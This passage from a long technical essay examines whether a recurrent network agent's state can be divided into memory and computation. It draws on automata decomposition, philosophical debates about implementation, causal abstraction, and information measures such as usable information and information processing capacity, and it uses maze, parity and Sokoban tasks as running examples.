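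No smooth change of coordinates on the plane can keep the vector fixed, because the eigenvalues would have to change from $\pm i$ to 1. But if the network also contains a clock $n$ that counts steps modulo 4, the analyst can use as coordinates the clock and the vector rotated back by $n$ quarter turns. In these coordinates the colour stays fixed and only the clock changes. A step count kept only by the analyst would not make this separation possible, because it is not part of the network's state.

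The agent needs no clock in the maze task because the maze always appears at step 5. At that step, the vector points up for red and down for blue, so the agent can learn to read the vertical axis. If the delay varied at random, the agent would need to track time to use the stored colour.

### Resets and groups

One can answer the sceptic by looking for elementary components into which any such system can be broken down. A finite automaton has a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them on each input. A recurrent network whose numbers have limited precision is a finite automaton with an enormous number of states.

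In the 1960s, the mathematicians Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a chain of elementary machines can simulate any finite automaton. Each machine in the chain sees the input and the states of the machines before it. The chain needs only two types of machine, reset machines and group machines. A reset machine either keeps its state or jumps to a particular state regardless of its previous one. A group machine rearranges its states without merging any of them, so every move has an inverse. The group machines can all be built on simple groups, which do not break down into smaller ones.

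Both reset machines and group machines can serve as memory, so resets cannot be identified with memory and groups with computation. A reset machine holds whatever the last reset wrote. A parity counter swaps its two states when the input is 1 and leaves them alone when it is 0, so it is a group machine with no resets. But the parity is exactly what the agent in Allchin's task has to remember, so labelling the counter as pure computation would imply that the agent has no memory.

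Marzen and Crutchfield (2019), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, give a one-unit network that combines the two types:

$$h_t = x_t\,(1 - h_{t-1}).$$

The unit's state $h$ resets to 0 when the input $x_t$ is 0 and flips when it is 1. The unit predicts a random stream in which 1s always come in runs of even length between 0s. When $h = 1$, the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd, so the next symbol must be 1.

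A chain of two elementary machines can simulate this unit. Let $p$ flip at every 1, and let $r$ copy $p$ at every 0. Then $h$ is 1 exactly when $p$ and $r$ differ, as in this example, where the network starts in the middle of a run:

| Input | $p$ (group) | $r$ (reset) | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

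The chain has two bits and the network has one, so $p$ and $r$ are parts of the simulation, not of the network. The theorem also doesn't assign memory to one machine and computation to the other. The reset machine stores a parity that the group machine computed, but the group machine also has to store its own count. The theorem does separate losing information from preserving it, because a reset merges distinct states and a group move never does. Relabelling the states doesn't change that difference, but it isn't the difference between memory and computation.

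### What the network could work out again

Another reply defines memory by a counterfactual. Suppose that part of the state holds some content $X$, and call the remaining state $r_t$. If some function $\varphi$ gives

$$X = \varphi(o_t, r_t),$$

then $X$ counts as the product of computation, because the present observation and the rest of the state would be enough to work it out again. If there is no such function, $X$ counts as memory. This gives sensible verdicts on several of the hard cases. The parity bit is memory, because neither the current symbol nor anything else in the state determines it. The turning bit is memory whether or not it moves. For a late planner in the maze task, the next move is the product of computation, since it follows from the colour, the walls and the agent's square, all of which the state still holds.

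Whether part of the state counts as memory depends on who has to recompute its content. In the two-number network where $c$ reads from $m$, an outside observer could recover the colour from $c$ once $c$ has settled, so $m$ would stop being memory on the definition above. But the network itself cannot restore $m$. It is therefore better to count content as recomputable only if the network's own update restores it within some number of steps. An analyst can test this by erasing the content and checking whether it returns. In this network, it returns to $c$ but not to $m$.

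Redundancy causes more trouble for the criterion. If a network keeps the colour in two places and repairs either copy from the other, neither copy counts as memory on its own, although erasing both destroys the colour permanently. The analyst therefore has to test combinations of parts as well as single parts. Similarly, the colour $s$ and the product $sq$, which indicates whether the correct door is on the left, can each be recovered from the other while the maze is in view, because the layout $q$ is then observable. The criterion therefore treats them alike, even though the agent saw $s$ and calculated $sq$.

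The criterion also has the coordinate problem, because "the remaining state" has a meaning only after someone has divided the state. If $m$ holds the colour and $c$ is zero, the colour cannot be recovered from $c$, but it can be if $c$ is replaced with $c + m$.

### Rocks, clocks and records

Philosophers have similarly disputed whether any physical system can count as performing any computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system can. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it.

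Putnam considers an object such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so it passes through seven distinct states, one per minute. If "A" stands for the rock's first, third, fifth or seventh state, and "B" for its second, fourth or sixth, the rock goes through ABABABA, just like an automaton that alternates between states A and B. A similar labeling works for any other automaton without inputs.

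Chalmers objects that an implementation also has to behave correctly in circumstances that did not arise. If its surroundings had been slightly different, the rock might not have gone through the same sequence of states. The automaton may also have transitions that it never made in those seven minutes, and Putnam's mapping matches nothing in the rock to them.

Chalmers shows that a system can still meet the stricter standard in this reply for every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock, which runs reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. For automata with inputs, the system needs a dial, a record of all its inputs and the right outputs. For example, a machine with a dial and such a record that answers "zero" to every number would count as implementing a machine that tests each number for primality before answering "zero".

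If an analyst can group states freely, even a recurrent state that only stores observations can be described as containing a plan. Suppose a late planner stores the colour and the maze until it moves. An analyst could define "has planned left, up, up, right" as the set of all states that hold a colour and a maze for which that is the best route. The agent would then enter this "planned" state at step 5, before working out any moves. Under this standard, early and late planners implement the same computation, because storing the problem counts as solving it.

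Chalmers's solution is to describe a computation as a set of components, each with its own rule for changing in response to the others, and to require a separate region of the physical system for each component. The rules must hold for every combination of component values, including combinations that never occur. A system that relied on records could satisfy this only if every component recorded the previous values of all the components. With three components, the records would triple in length at each step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times longer after 100 steps. A recurrent state of fixed size and limited precision could not store them.

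Two subspaces that share all their units do not occupy separate regions. Chalmers thinks some form of independence is essential, because the requirement for parts would be empty without it, but he leaves open whether a form weaker than separate regions would be enough. In a recurrent network, a natural candidate for this weaker form is that an analyst can set each subspace to any of its usual values without changing the other.

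In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied to Chalmers that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. This claim is weaker than Putnam's. Recordings of an agent give an analyst only a trace of the agent's behavior. To learn what the agent would have done from other states, the analyst has to put it in those states.

### Causal abstraction

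Interpretability researchers now use a precise version of this idea, called causal abstraction. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if intervening on the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Typically, the analyst swaps part of the state between two inputs, as in the search for a colour subspace, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap.

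In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat whether a system implements an algorithm as dependent on which changes of coordinates are allowed. They need to allow some changes because earlier work on a network trained to compare pairs of objects found the expected algorithm only after rotating the state. But any invertible change counts as causally exact if the analyst may also redefine the interventions.

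One of their examples is a circuit with four binary inputs. In the first version, $B_1$ is 1 when the first two inputs match, $B_2$ is 1 when the last two match, and the output is 1 when $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. In the second version, $D_1$ is the same as $B_1$, but $D_2$ holds the final answer and the output copies it. An invertible function converts one version into the other, since $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. So the last step computes the answer in the first version but only relays a stored result in the second.

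If the analyst may only set variables to fixed values, the two versions allow different interventions. In the version that contains $B_1$, the analyst can simply set it to 0. To get the same effect in the other version, the analyst has to fix $D_1$ and give $D_2$ a new rule that ignores the first two inputs. Geiger and colleagues raise the worry that such operations are too unnatural to support a claim of implementation.

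Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the method becomes trivial if the change of coordinates can be any invertible function within each layer. Any network can then match any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer keeps all the information in the input.
- Some state of every layer leads to each possible output.
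- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

In experiments, flexible maps fitted algorithms even to networks that could not do the task. One task was to decide, given two pairs of vectors, whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. The maps predicted the effect of interventions on this task more than 80% of the time in networks with random weights. Another task was to identify which of two named people receives something, and the maps matched the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights.

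The proof covers networks without loops. An analyst can unroll a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps, but new observations arrive at each step, so the theorem does not apply unchanged. The assumption that every layer keeps all the information is also doubtful for agents, whose states tend to lose information that does not matter for control. If an agent has erased the maze's layout from its state and kept only its route, an analyst cannot recover the walls by changing coordinates. Forgetting therefore limits which algorithms an analyst can attribute to a network, at least if traces too faint to affect the output count as forgotten.

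The flexible maps also had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit the maps. An analyst can learn little about how the network works from a map that works only on the examples it was fitted to.

Most researchers try to solve this problem by allowing only linear maps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this restriction is not enough. Suppose we add a unit to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections and so cannot affect anything. Suppose also that another direction in the state controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If a map treats a diagonal between the two as a single feature, the verb's number appears to depend on the subject's gender, because overwriting that feature with its value from another sentence carries the gender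 signal into the direction that controls the verb.

*Parasite Features* proves that such features exist for invertible linear maps whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Such features also turned up in practice. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, a slightly extended rotation revealed a two-dimensional subspace that appeared to carry the 1 in two-digit addition. Swapping its contents changed the answers as predicted. But removing the subspace lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much as removing a random one, so the model probably did not need it.

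The same thing could happen in the maze task. At step 7, an early planner's state may contain a leftover trace of the colour, along with a direction that controls its next move. A search for "the colour subspace" could combine the two into one subspace, and swapping red for blue there would then redirect the agent as if it were still using the colour.

### Fixing the reader and the task

The remaining reply to the sceptic accepts that storage is always storage for some reader, and specifies the reader first. In an agent, the readers are the output layer and the agent's own next update, since nothing else uses the state, and training has fixed both. Any change of coordinates that alters the state also alters these readers to match. Whether the agent's later moves depend on the colour in its state at step 5 is therefore independent of the coordinates, but whether the colour lies in a certain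 plane is not.

The task supplies the rest of the description, including the variables to look for, the length of the delay and the range of situations to test. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something, which show what a reader adds. The part must carry the information, the system must use that information in the task, and the part must be able to be wrong. The leftover colour in an early planner meets only the first condition, while the colour in a late planner meets all three, because an analyst can send the agent to the wrong door by overwriting red with blue.

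Once the reader and the task are fixed, the results on causal abstraction suggest how to restrict the search. The analyst should choose the class of allowed coordinate changes in advance and check that the same search finds much less in a network with random weights. The division should predict the effects of interventions in mazes not used in the search, including held-out combinations of colour and layout. Each part should be adjustable without altering the other. Removing a part should also impair the job assigned to it, a test that would expose most parasite features.

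Under these restrictions, a claim such as "this plane stores the colour during the blank steps, and route-finding happens elsewhere" can be false, so it has content. The claim is still relative to the analyst's choices, but that does not make it subjective. Chalmers makes the same point about computation in general: an observer can choose among several descriptions of a system, but whether the system fits a given description is objective. An analyst who looks at the turning vector on every step and one who looks on every fourth step may disagree about whether to call it storage, but they will agree that an agent whose vector is erased at step 3 lacks the information it needs to choose the right door.

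## Whether information measures can divide the state

Some of the disputes about description would disappear if an analyst could measure memory with a number that did not depend on the coordinates. Mutual information is such a number. For two variables $X$ and $Y$, it is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$, the entropy of $X$, is the average number of bits it takes to specify $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average number it still takes for someone who knows $Y$. If the cue in the maze task is red half the time and blue half the time, its colour has an entropy of 1 bit. A state that determines the colour has 1 bit of mutual information with it, whether the network encodes the colour in one unit or in a tangled function of all of them.

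### Past and future information

The past information of a state, $I(h;\text{past})$, measures how much the state reveals about the inputs the network has already received, and its future information, $I(h;\text{future})$, measures the same for the inputs still to come. The state depends on the future only through the past, so its future information cannot exceed its past information.

A network that only has to predict should keep whatever helps with prediction and drop the rest. The information bottleneck expresses this as a minimisation,

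$$\min\; I(h;\text{past}) - \beta\, I(h;\text{future}),$$

over all ways of encoding the past, where a larger $\beta$ makes future information worth more. Solving it for every $\beta$ traces out a frontier, the most future information that any encoding can have for a given amount of past information. A state below the frontier holds details of the past that do not help it predict.

*On Predictive Information in RNNs* (Dong, Oktay and colleagues, 2019) compares trained networks with this frontier. The networks had 32 units and learned to predict the motion of a damped spring under random forces, a task for which the frontier can be calculated exactly. Neuroscientists had earlier shown the same motion to neurons from a salamander's retina and found them close to the optimum.

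A network without noise can in theory hold unlimited information about its past, up to the precision of its numbers. Dong and colleagues therefore added noise to the state before the output layer read it, and measured the information that remained. Simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs trained without noise fell well short of the frontier, while networks trained with noise came close to it. At the same noise level, the networks trained with noise held more information about both the past and the future, so their advantage did not come simply from retaining less. LSTMs were less efficient than simpler networks, possibly because they were harder to train.

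The noise makes the measurement possible, but it also makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates again. If a state has a single normally distributed unit with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, the output layer receives $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = 0.5$ bits. If an analyst multiplies the unit's activity by ten and divides the output weight by ten, the noiseless network behaves as before, but the same noise now lets through $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 101 \approx 3.3$ bits. Units with a limited range, like those in the experiment, limit this rescaling but don't prevent it. Large amounts of information are also hard to estimate. One of the lower bounds that Dong and colleagues used cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples, so using it to confirm that a state holds 40 bits would take about $2^{40}$ samples, or a trillion.

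Marzen and Crutchfield found a similar inefficiency in networks that predicted symbols from small automata, for which they knew the best possible predictor. The best LSTM fell up to 5% short of the optimal accuracy. For the two automata they examined most closely, nearly all the predictors also used more bits than the optimal one. However, they counted the bits in the predictions and did not measure what the state holds.

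In the maze task, the agent sees only blank views after step 5. It can predict these without remembering anything, so every state has zero information about future observations. The analyst therefore has to redefine the future, and the correct moves are a better target. A late planner that keeps the whole maze has more past information than an early planner that keeps only its route, so the early planner is closer to the frontier. This difference arises because the early planner forgot the maze. If it had kept both the maze and the route, its past information would be the same as the late planner's.

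### Why thinking does not add information

Some agents run several internal updates, or ticks, for each observation. During a tick without new input, the next state depends only on the current one, $h' = F(h)$. For any quantity $X$ outside the network, the data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(h';X) \le I(h;X).$$

Anyone who has $h$ can calculate $h'$, so $h'$ cannot contain any information about $X$ that $h$ does not. This holds whether $X$ is the colour, the maze or the best route.

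Suppose an agent's state holds the colour, the walls, the doors and its square at step 5, and the agent then plans for ten ticks. Given a rule for breaking ties, these facts determine the best route, so the state contains complete information about the route before planning begins. Planning therefore cannot raise the mutual information between the state and the route, though it can fall if the agent discards the maze, so this measure can detect computation only when information is lost.

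*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of this puzzle. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned from the rules of its games without human examples. Both the rules and the learning algorithm have short descriptions, so by the classical measures the trained network contains almost no information, even though it plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues conclude that these measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and that computation can create information for an observer with limited power. Their measure concerns what a model can learn from a dataset, so it does not directly apply to a single recurrent state, but the state can also be analyzed with respect to an observer with limited computing power.

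### Usable information

An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, but an enemy who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses this example to motivate a measure that restricts the reader. The analyst first chooses a family $\mathcal{V}$ of readers, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that $h$ provides about $Y$ is

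$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h).$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$ is the lowest average surprise in bits, $-\log_2 f(Y \mid h)$, that any reader $f$ in the family achieves. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average surprise for readers in the family that do not receive $h$. If the family contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. With a restricted family, processing can increase usable information, as in the decryption example in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026).

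The choice of door in the maze task shows the increase. The correct side depends on the product $sq$ of the cue's colour and the side of the red door. With all four combinations equally likely, a state $(s, q)$ has 1 bit of mutual information with the correct side but, for linear classifiers, 0 bits of usable information. If a tick changes the state to $(s, sq)$, the mutual information stays at 1 bit and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

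An analyst could therefore track usable information about the route from tick to tick and treat a rise without new input as computation. This would make sense of planning, in which the agent already has the facts and converts them into a form it can act on. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can be high in total information but low in usable information.

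The result depends on which readers the family $\mathcal{V}$ contains. In the networks that Driscoll and colleagues trained, a ring of remembered directions rotated towards the output layer when it was time to respond. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every linear reader, the rotation doesn't change the usable information, because some reader could already read the ring. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the network's own output layer, usable information rises from near zero and the rotation counts as computation. Both choices are valid, but only the second is limited to a reader that the network actually has.

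### Information processing capacity

To measure usable information, the analyst must name what to predict from the state. Information processing capacity, introduced in 2012, instead covers every function of the past inputs at once, using a linear reader. The two measures are related. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* shows that usable information becomes the coefficient of determination, $R^2$, under natural restrictions on the reader, and capacity is a quantity of the same kind.

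To measure it, the analyst drives the network with random inputs $u(t)$, each drawn independently from the same distribution. After an initial period, the analyst records the $N$ state variables $h_1(t), \dots, h_N(t)$ and picks a target $z(t)$, which is some function of the inputs so far. The capacity for that target is

$$C[z] = 1 - \frac{\min_w \big\langle \big(z - \sum_i w_i h_i\big)^2 \big\rangle}{\langle z^2 \rangle},$$

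where the angle brackets are averages over time. It is 1 if some weighted sum of the state variables reproduces the target exactly, and 0 if no weighted sum is any help.

The target $u(t-5)$ tests whether the network can recall the input from five steps ago. The target $u(t-2)\,u(t-5)$ also requires multiplication, which the linear reader cannot do, so the network must do it. To avoid counting anything twice, the analyst uses targets that are uncorrelated with one another. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, products of Legendre polynomials have this property. The first two nonconstant Legendre polynomials are $u$ and $(3u^2 - 1)/2$. The degree of a target is the sum of the degrees of its polynomials. Targets of degree 1 measure plain recall, or linear memory, and targets of higher degree measure nonlinear computation on remembered inputs.

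### Why the capacities add up to the number of variables

The central theorem is that the capacities for any set of uncorrelated targets add up to at most $N$. To see why, subtract its average from each state variable and assume that none is a weighted sum of the others. The analyst can then recombine them into $N$ uncorrelated variables $e_1, \dots, e_N$, each with variance 1, without changing what a linear reader can do. For targets $y_1, y_2, \dots$ that also have variance 1 and average 0,

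$$C[y_l] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \langle y_l\, e_i \rangle^2.$$

For a fixed $i$, the sum of $\langle y_l\, e_i \rangle^2$ over all targets is the share of the variance of $e_i$ that the targets explain. This share is at most 1, so the total over all $N$ variables is at most $N$.

The total capacity is exactly $N$ if the targets cover every function of past inputs and each $e_i$ is such a function. The second condition requires fading memory, meaning that the influence of the starting state dies out. All networks that meet both conditions and have the same number of linearly independent variables therefore have the same total capacity. Training can change which functions these networks compute, but not their total capacity.

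The agent in Allchin's task has to track a running parity, which breaks the second condition. With inputs of $\pm 1$, the parity is the product of every input since the start, $p_t = p_{t-1}\,u_t$. It has no correlation with any function of the last 10 or the last 1,000 inputs, because the earlier inputs make it equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ whatever the recent ones were. The measured capacity is therefore zero, although the unit stores a bit perfectly and updates it at every step. A total below $N$ could come from a network that remembers for too long, as well as from one that noise or chaos has made unreliable.

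### Two bits arranged differently

Suppose a network receives two independent inputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Every function of them is a constant plus a weighted sum of $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_1u_2$, so three targets are enough.

| | State $(u_1, u_2)$ | State $(u_1, u_1u_2)$ | State $(u_1, u_2, u_1u_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the inputs | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
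| Capacity for $u_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capacity for $u_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Capacity for $u_1u_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear capacity | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second-degree capacity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total capacity | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The first two states determine each other, since $u_2 = u_1 \times u_1u_2$. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish them, but capacity shows that one holds the inputs unchanged and the other holds a product. The third state contains no more information than the others, but its extra variable makes more of that information available to a linear reader.

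A state's total capacity can differ from the number of bits it holds. The state $\big(u_1,\; u_2(1+u_1)/\sqrt{2}\big)$ has a linear capacity of 1.5 and a second-degree capacity of 0.5, for a total of 2. But its second variable is zero whenever $u_1 = -1$, which erases $u_2$ half the time, so the state holds only 1.5 bits. Without noise, shrinking a variable to a millionth of its size also leaves the capacity unchanged, because the reader can multiply it by a million. A leftover trace far too faint to affect the agent's behaviour therefore counts as much as a strong signal.

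### The trade-off between recall and nonlinear computation

If total capacity stays the same, a network that gains capacity for nonlinear functions must lose capacity for recall. *A refined information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis of memory* (Schulte to Brinke, Dick and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off in an echo state network, a recurrent network with random, fixed recurrent weights and a trained linear output. As long as the recurrent weights of its 50 tanh units were weak enough for old inputs to fade, total capacity stayed close to 50 regardless of input strength. Weak inputs kept the units in the nearly straight middle of the tanh curve, so almost all the capacity was linear. Stronger inputs pushed the units into the curved parts and moved capacity to higher-degree functions. The original 2012 study had found the same shift in a similar network, a one-variable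 equation and a simulated chemical reaction.

The profile of capacities also helped predict performance. As the highest degree increased, the network got better at reporting whether two inputs differed. As the longest delay increased, it got better at naming which of ten input streams had been active some steps earlier. It could not do this at delays as long as its longest measured memory, partly because capacity at the longest delays was very small.

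Plotting capacity against delay can also indicate when a computation takes place, which a single total would not show. In a chain of 64 coupled oscillators, Schulte to Brinke and colleagues found that nonlinear capacity grew with the age of the input before it declined. This suggests that the chain kept transforming an input for several steps after receiving it.

Inubushi and Yoshimura (2017), in *Reservoir Computing Beyond Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off*, explain the loss of memory by following a small difference in one input. In a network with a single unit, recurrent weight $J$, overall gain $g$ and activation function $\varphi$, a difference $\delta_0$ becomes, after $n$ steps,

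$$\delta_n = (gJ)^n \Big(\prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \varphi'(a_j)\Big)\, \delta_0,$$

where $a_j$ is the total input to the unit at step $j$. In a linear network every $\varphi'(a_j)$ is 1, so the final difference reveals the initial one. In a nonlinear network the product depends on all the other inputs, and a reader who does not know them faces something like random noise. By the data-processing inequality, the mutual information between $\delta_0$ and $\delta_n$ is then no higher than in the linear network.

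Inubushi and Yoshimura conclude that any nonlinearity degrades memory. Their argument is convincing for small differences, but a network can also store information by settling at one of several stable points. The tanh unit that stores the colour of the cue does this, while its linear counterpart, $h_t = 2h_{t-1}$, grows without limit. Inubushi and Yoshimura themselves cite earlier work in which nonlinear units extended a network's memory by correcting errors. The researchers who introduced capacity also drew a milder conclusion from their simulations, that nonlinear networks transform past inputs without necessarily losing them. In the two-bit example, changing $(u_1, u_2)$ to $(u_1, u_1u_2)$ halves the linear memory but loses no information.

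### Ways around the trade-off

The theorem fixes total capacity, but most tasks need only a small part of it. In the maze task, the colour matters exactly five steps after it appears, so capacity for the view two steps ago is useless then. Iacob and Dambre (2024), in *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks*, argue that a network can improve only by moving capacity to the delays and degrees the task requires. Their networks place units at points in space and delay each signal in proportion to the distance it travels. A delay is a linear operation, so the network can keep old inputs intact without giving up nonlinear units. On a benchmark that depends on inputs up to 30 steps old, these networks gained nonlinear capacity at long delays without losing the linear memory the task needed.

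Inubushi and Yoshimura instead gave some of their 100 units a linear activation function and left the rest as tanh units. The task was to compute $\sin(\nu u)$ for an input $u$ from $\tau$ steps earlier, so they could vary the nonlinearity $\nu$ and the memory $\tau$ separately. Fully linear networks did better than fully nonlinear ones when $\tau$ was large and $\nu$ small, and worse when $\tau$ was small and $\nu$ large. Mixtures beat both over a broad range in between. Making a small share of the units linear also roughly halved the error in predicting a chaotic laser's output three steps ahead.

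The balance also depends on noise. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (Matsumura and Haga, 2025) tested whether noisy echo state networks could compute whether the current bit differed from the one ten steps earlier. No linear network can do this. The tanh networks also failed when inputs were weak, but above a threshold input strength their capacity for the task rose steeply, and more steeply in larger networks. The threshold was proportional to the cube root of the noise, so a thousandfold reduction in noise lowered it tenfold.

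A plausible reason is that the first nonlinear term in $\tanh(x) = x - x^3/3 + \dots$ is cubic. Inputs of size $\sigma$ produce nonlinear effects of size $\sigma^3$, which exceed the noise once $\sigma$ exceeds the cube root of the noise level. With almost no noise, a linear readout can amplify tiny nonlinear effects, so a network that looks linear has a large capacity for nonlinear functions. An analyst who records a simulated network at full numerical precision may therefore attribute much more computation to it than its own, less sensitive output layer could use.

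### Memory that looks like computation

The measure assumes that any nonlinearity in the result arose in the network. This fails if the inputs are already nonlinear functions of the signal, because the network can then appear to compute merely by remembering them. Schulte to Brinke and colleagues tested a simulated network of spiking neurons in which each input value excited a different neighbourhood of neurons. The encoding and the network together reached 68.6% of the maximum capacity. After they subtracted everything the network could have obtained by remembering its encoded inputs, about 2.5% of the maximum remained. This is a lower bound on the network's own computation, since the subtraction may also remove some of it, but much of the original figure clearly came from the encoding.

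Many agents have the same problem, because an agent that sees images usually passes them through a separate vision network before they reach the recurrent state. If that network already identifies walls and doors, the state can have high capacity for nonlinear functions of the pixels even if the recurrent part only stores what it receives.

### Agents whose inputs depend on their actions

Adding up capacities can overstate what an agent's state stores, because the agent's observations are rarely independent. Suppose that two successive inputs of $\pm 1$ agree 90% of the time, so their correlation is 0.8. A one-variable state that stores only $u_1$ has a capacity of 1 for $u_1$ and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for $u_2$. These sum to 1.64, above the supposed limit of 1, even though the state never stored $u_2$.

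The analyst can restore the limit by making the targets uncorrelated. Keeping $u_1$ and replacing $u_2$ with the part that $u_1$ does not predict, $u_2 - 0.8u_1$, gives capacities of 1 and 0. Keeping $u_2$ and replacing $u_1$ with $u_1 - 0.8u_2$ gives 0.64 and 0.36 for the same state. The total is 1 in both cases, but what the state appears to remember depends on which input the analyst takes first. Constructing a complete set of uncorrelated targets is also often impractical for realistic data with long histories.

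An analyst could avoid this by disconnecting the agent from its environment and feeding it random observations. The theorem would then apply, provided the agent had fading memory. But an agent trained on the maze task would receive noise instead of a cue, a blank interval and a maze, and its gates might behave quite differently. The result would describe what the network can do with noise, which may not resemble what it does in the task.

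Actions cause a further problem, because an agent can store information in the world. In a version of the maze task where the agent can move during the blank steps and see a nearby wall, it might walk to the left wall after a red cue and to the right wall after a blue one. Its state at step 4 would then have 1 bit of mutual information with the cue's colour even if it carried nothing over from step 3, because the wall in view reveals the cue.

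Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, deal with this by asking what the past reveals about an action beyond what the current observation does. They write $z_i$ for the observation, action and reward at step $i$, and estimate

$$I(a_t;\, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1} \mid o_t) \le \log_2 K,$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of distinct memory values with which any agent could produce the same behaviour. In the version with walls, an agent that went to the red door only because it stood at the left wall would score zero. The estimate comes from behaviour alone, so it requires neither random inputs nor access to the network.

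Dann and colleagues applied this to agents trained on 49 Atari games, with 10,000 recorded games for each. The agents had no recurrent state and received the last four frames of the game. To find out which frames each agent's decisions depended on, the researchers split the estimate by frame age and kept only values larger than those they got after replacing the actions with random ones. Some agents used the earlier frames much more than others.

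The estimate is a lower bound, and it can be very loose. It can't exceed the information needed to specify an action, which is at most 2 bits in the maze task, where there are four possible moves. An early planner and a late planner may both hold far more than that, but if they make the same moves, the estimate is the same for both.

An analyst can condition on the current observation and also restrict the reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what a reader can get from one variable beyond what another already provides. For an agent, the analyst could measure how much a linear reader can learn from the state about the remaining moves, beyond what is in view. This measure does not require independent inputs. Unlike capacity, however, it requires the analyst to decide in advance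 what to look for, and it has the usual weaknesses of a probe.

### What the four views can take from the measures

Finding one subspace with mostly linear capacity and another with mostly nonlinear capacity would support the view that memory and computation occupy separate parts of the state, but it would not guarantee a double dissociation. The state $(u_1, u_1u_2)$ divides perfectly by degree, with degree 1 in the first variable and degree 2 in the second. However, the second variable is also the network's only record of $u_2$, so erasing it to remove the computation would permanently destroy the record of a past observation.

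Capacity helps the dynamic view by correcting one failure of fixed-point analysis, which found no memory in the chain of six units that pass a value along. The chain has a linear capacity of exactly 6, one for each of the last six inputs. The trade-off also gives the view a more precise distinction, between updates that preserve inputs in linear form and updates that combine them nonlinearly. But this differs from the distinction between staying still and moving, and the parity unit shows that it misses some storage altogether.

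Someone who regards memory as part of processing can point out that the capacity for a function such as $u(t-2)\,u(t-5)$ measures both, because the network had to multiply the two inputs and also store either them or their product. Only the degree-1 capacities look like storage alone, and even those can include computation, since adding up evidence is linear.

The tiger problem shows how much this division depends on how the state is described. Suppose an analyst feeds three independent random sounds to each of two agents, one that stores the log-odds $\ell$ that the tiger is on the left and one that stores the probability $b$. The log-odds are proportional to the sum of the sounds, so the first agent's capacity is entirely linear. The probability is a nonlinear function of the same sum, and about 13% of the second agent's capacity is of degree 3. The first state would therefore count as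 all memory and the second as about 87% memory, even though each number determines the other and the two agents would act identically with suitable output layers.

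## Whether a carried-over plan is memory or computation

In the maze task, the maze disappears before the first move, so the state has to carry both what the agent saw and what it worked out. What it worked out is easier to study in Sokoban, where the agent sees the whole board at every step. The agent walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's moves have no random effects.

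Apart from the time limit, which the agent cannot see, the best next move depends only on the current board. An agent with unlimited computation per move could therefore clear its recurrent state before every move and play equally well, so it would not need storage in the strict sense. If a trained agent carries a plan from one step to the next, that plan is an earlier result with few or no stored observations mixed in. It looks like computation because the agent worked it out, and like memory because the agent kept it.

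### Three layers and three ticks

Most of the evidence comes from one design, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). The architecture is general, with no built-in search procedure or model of how the board changes, so the agent has to learn any ability to plan through ordinary reinforcement learning.

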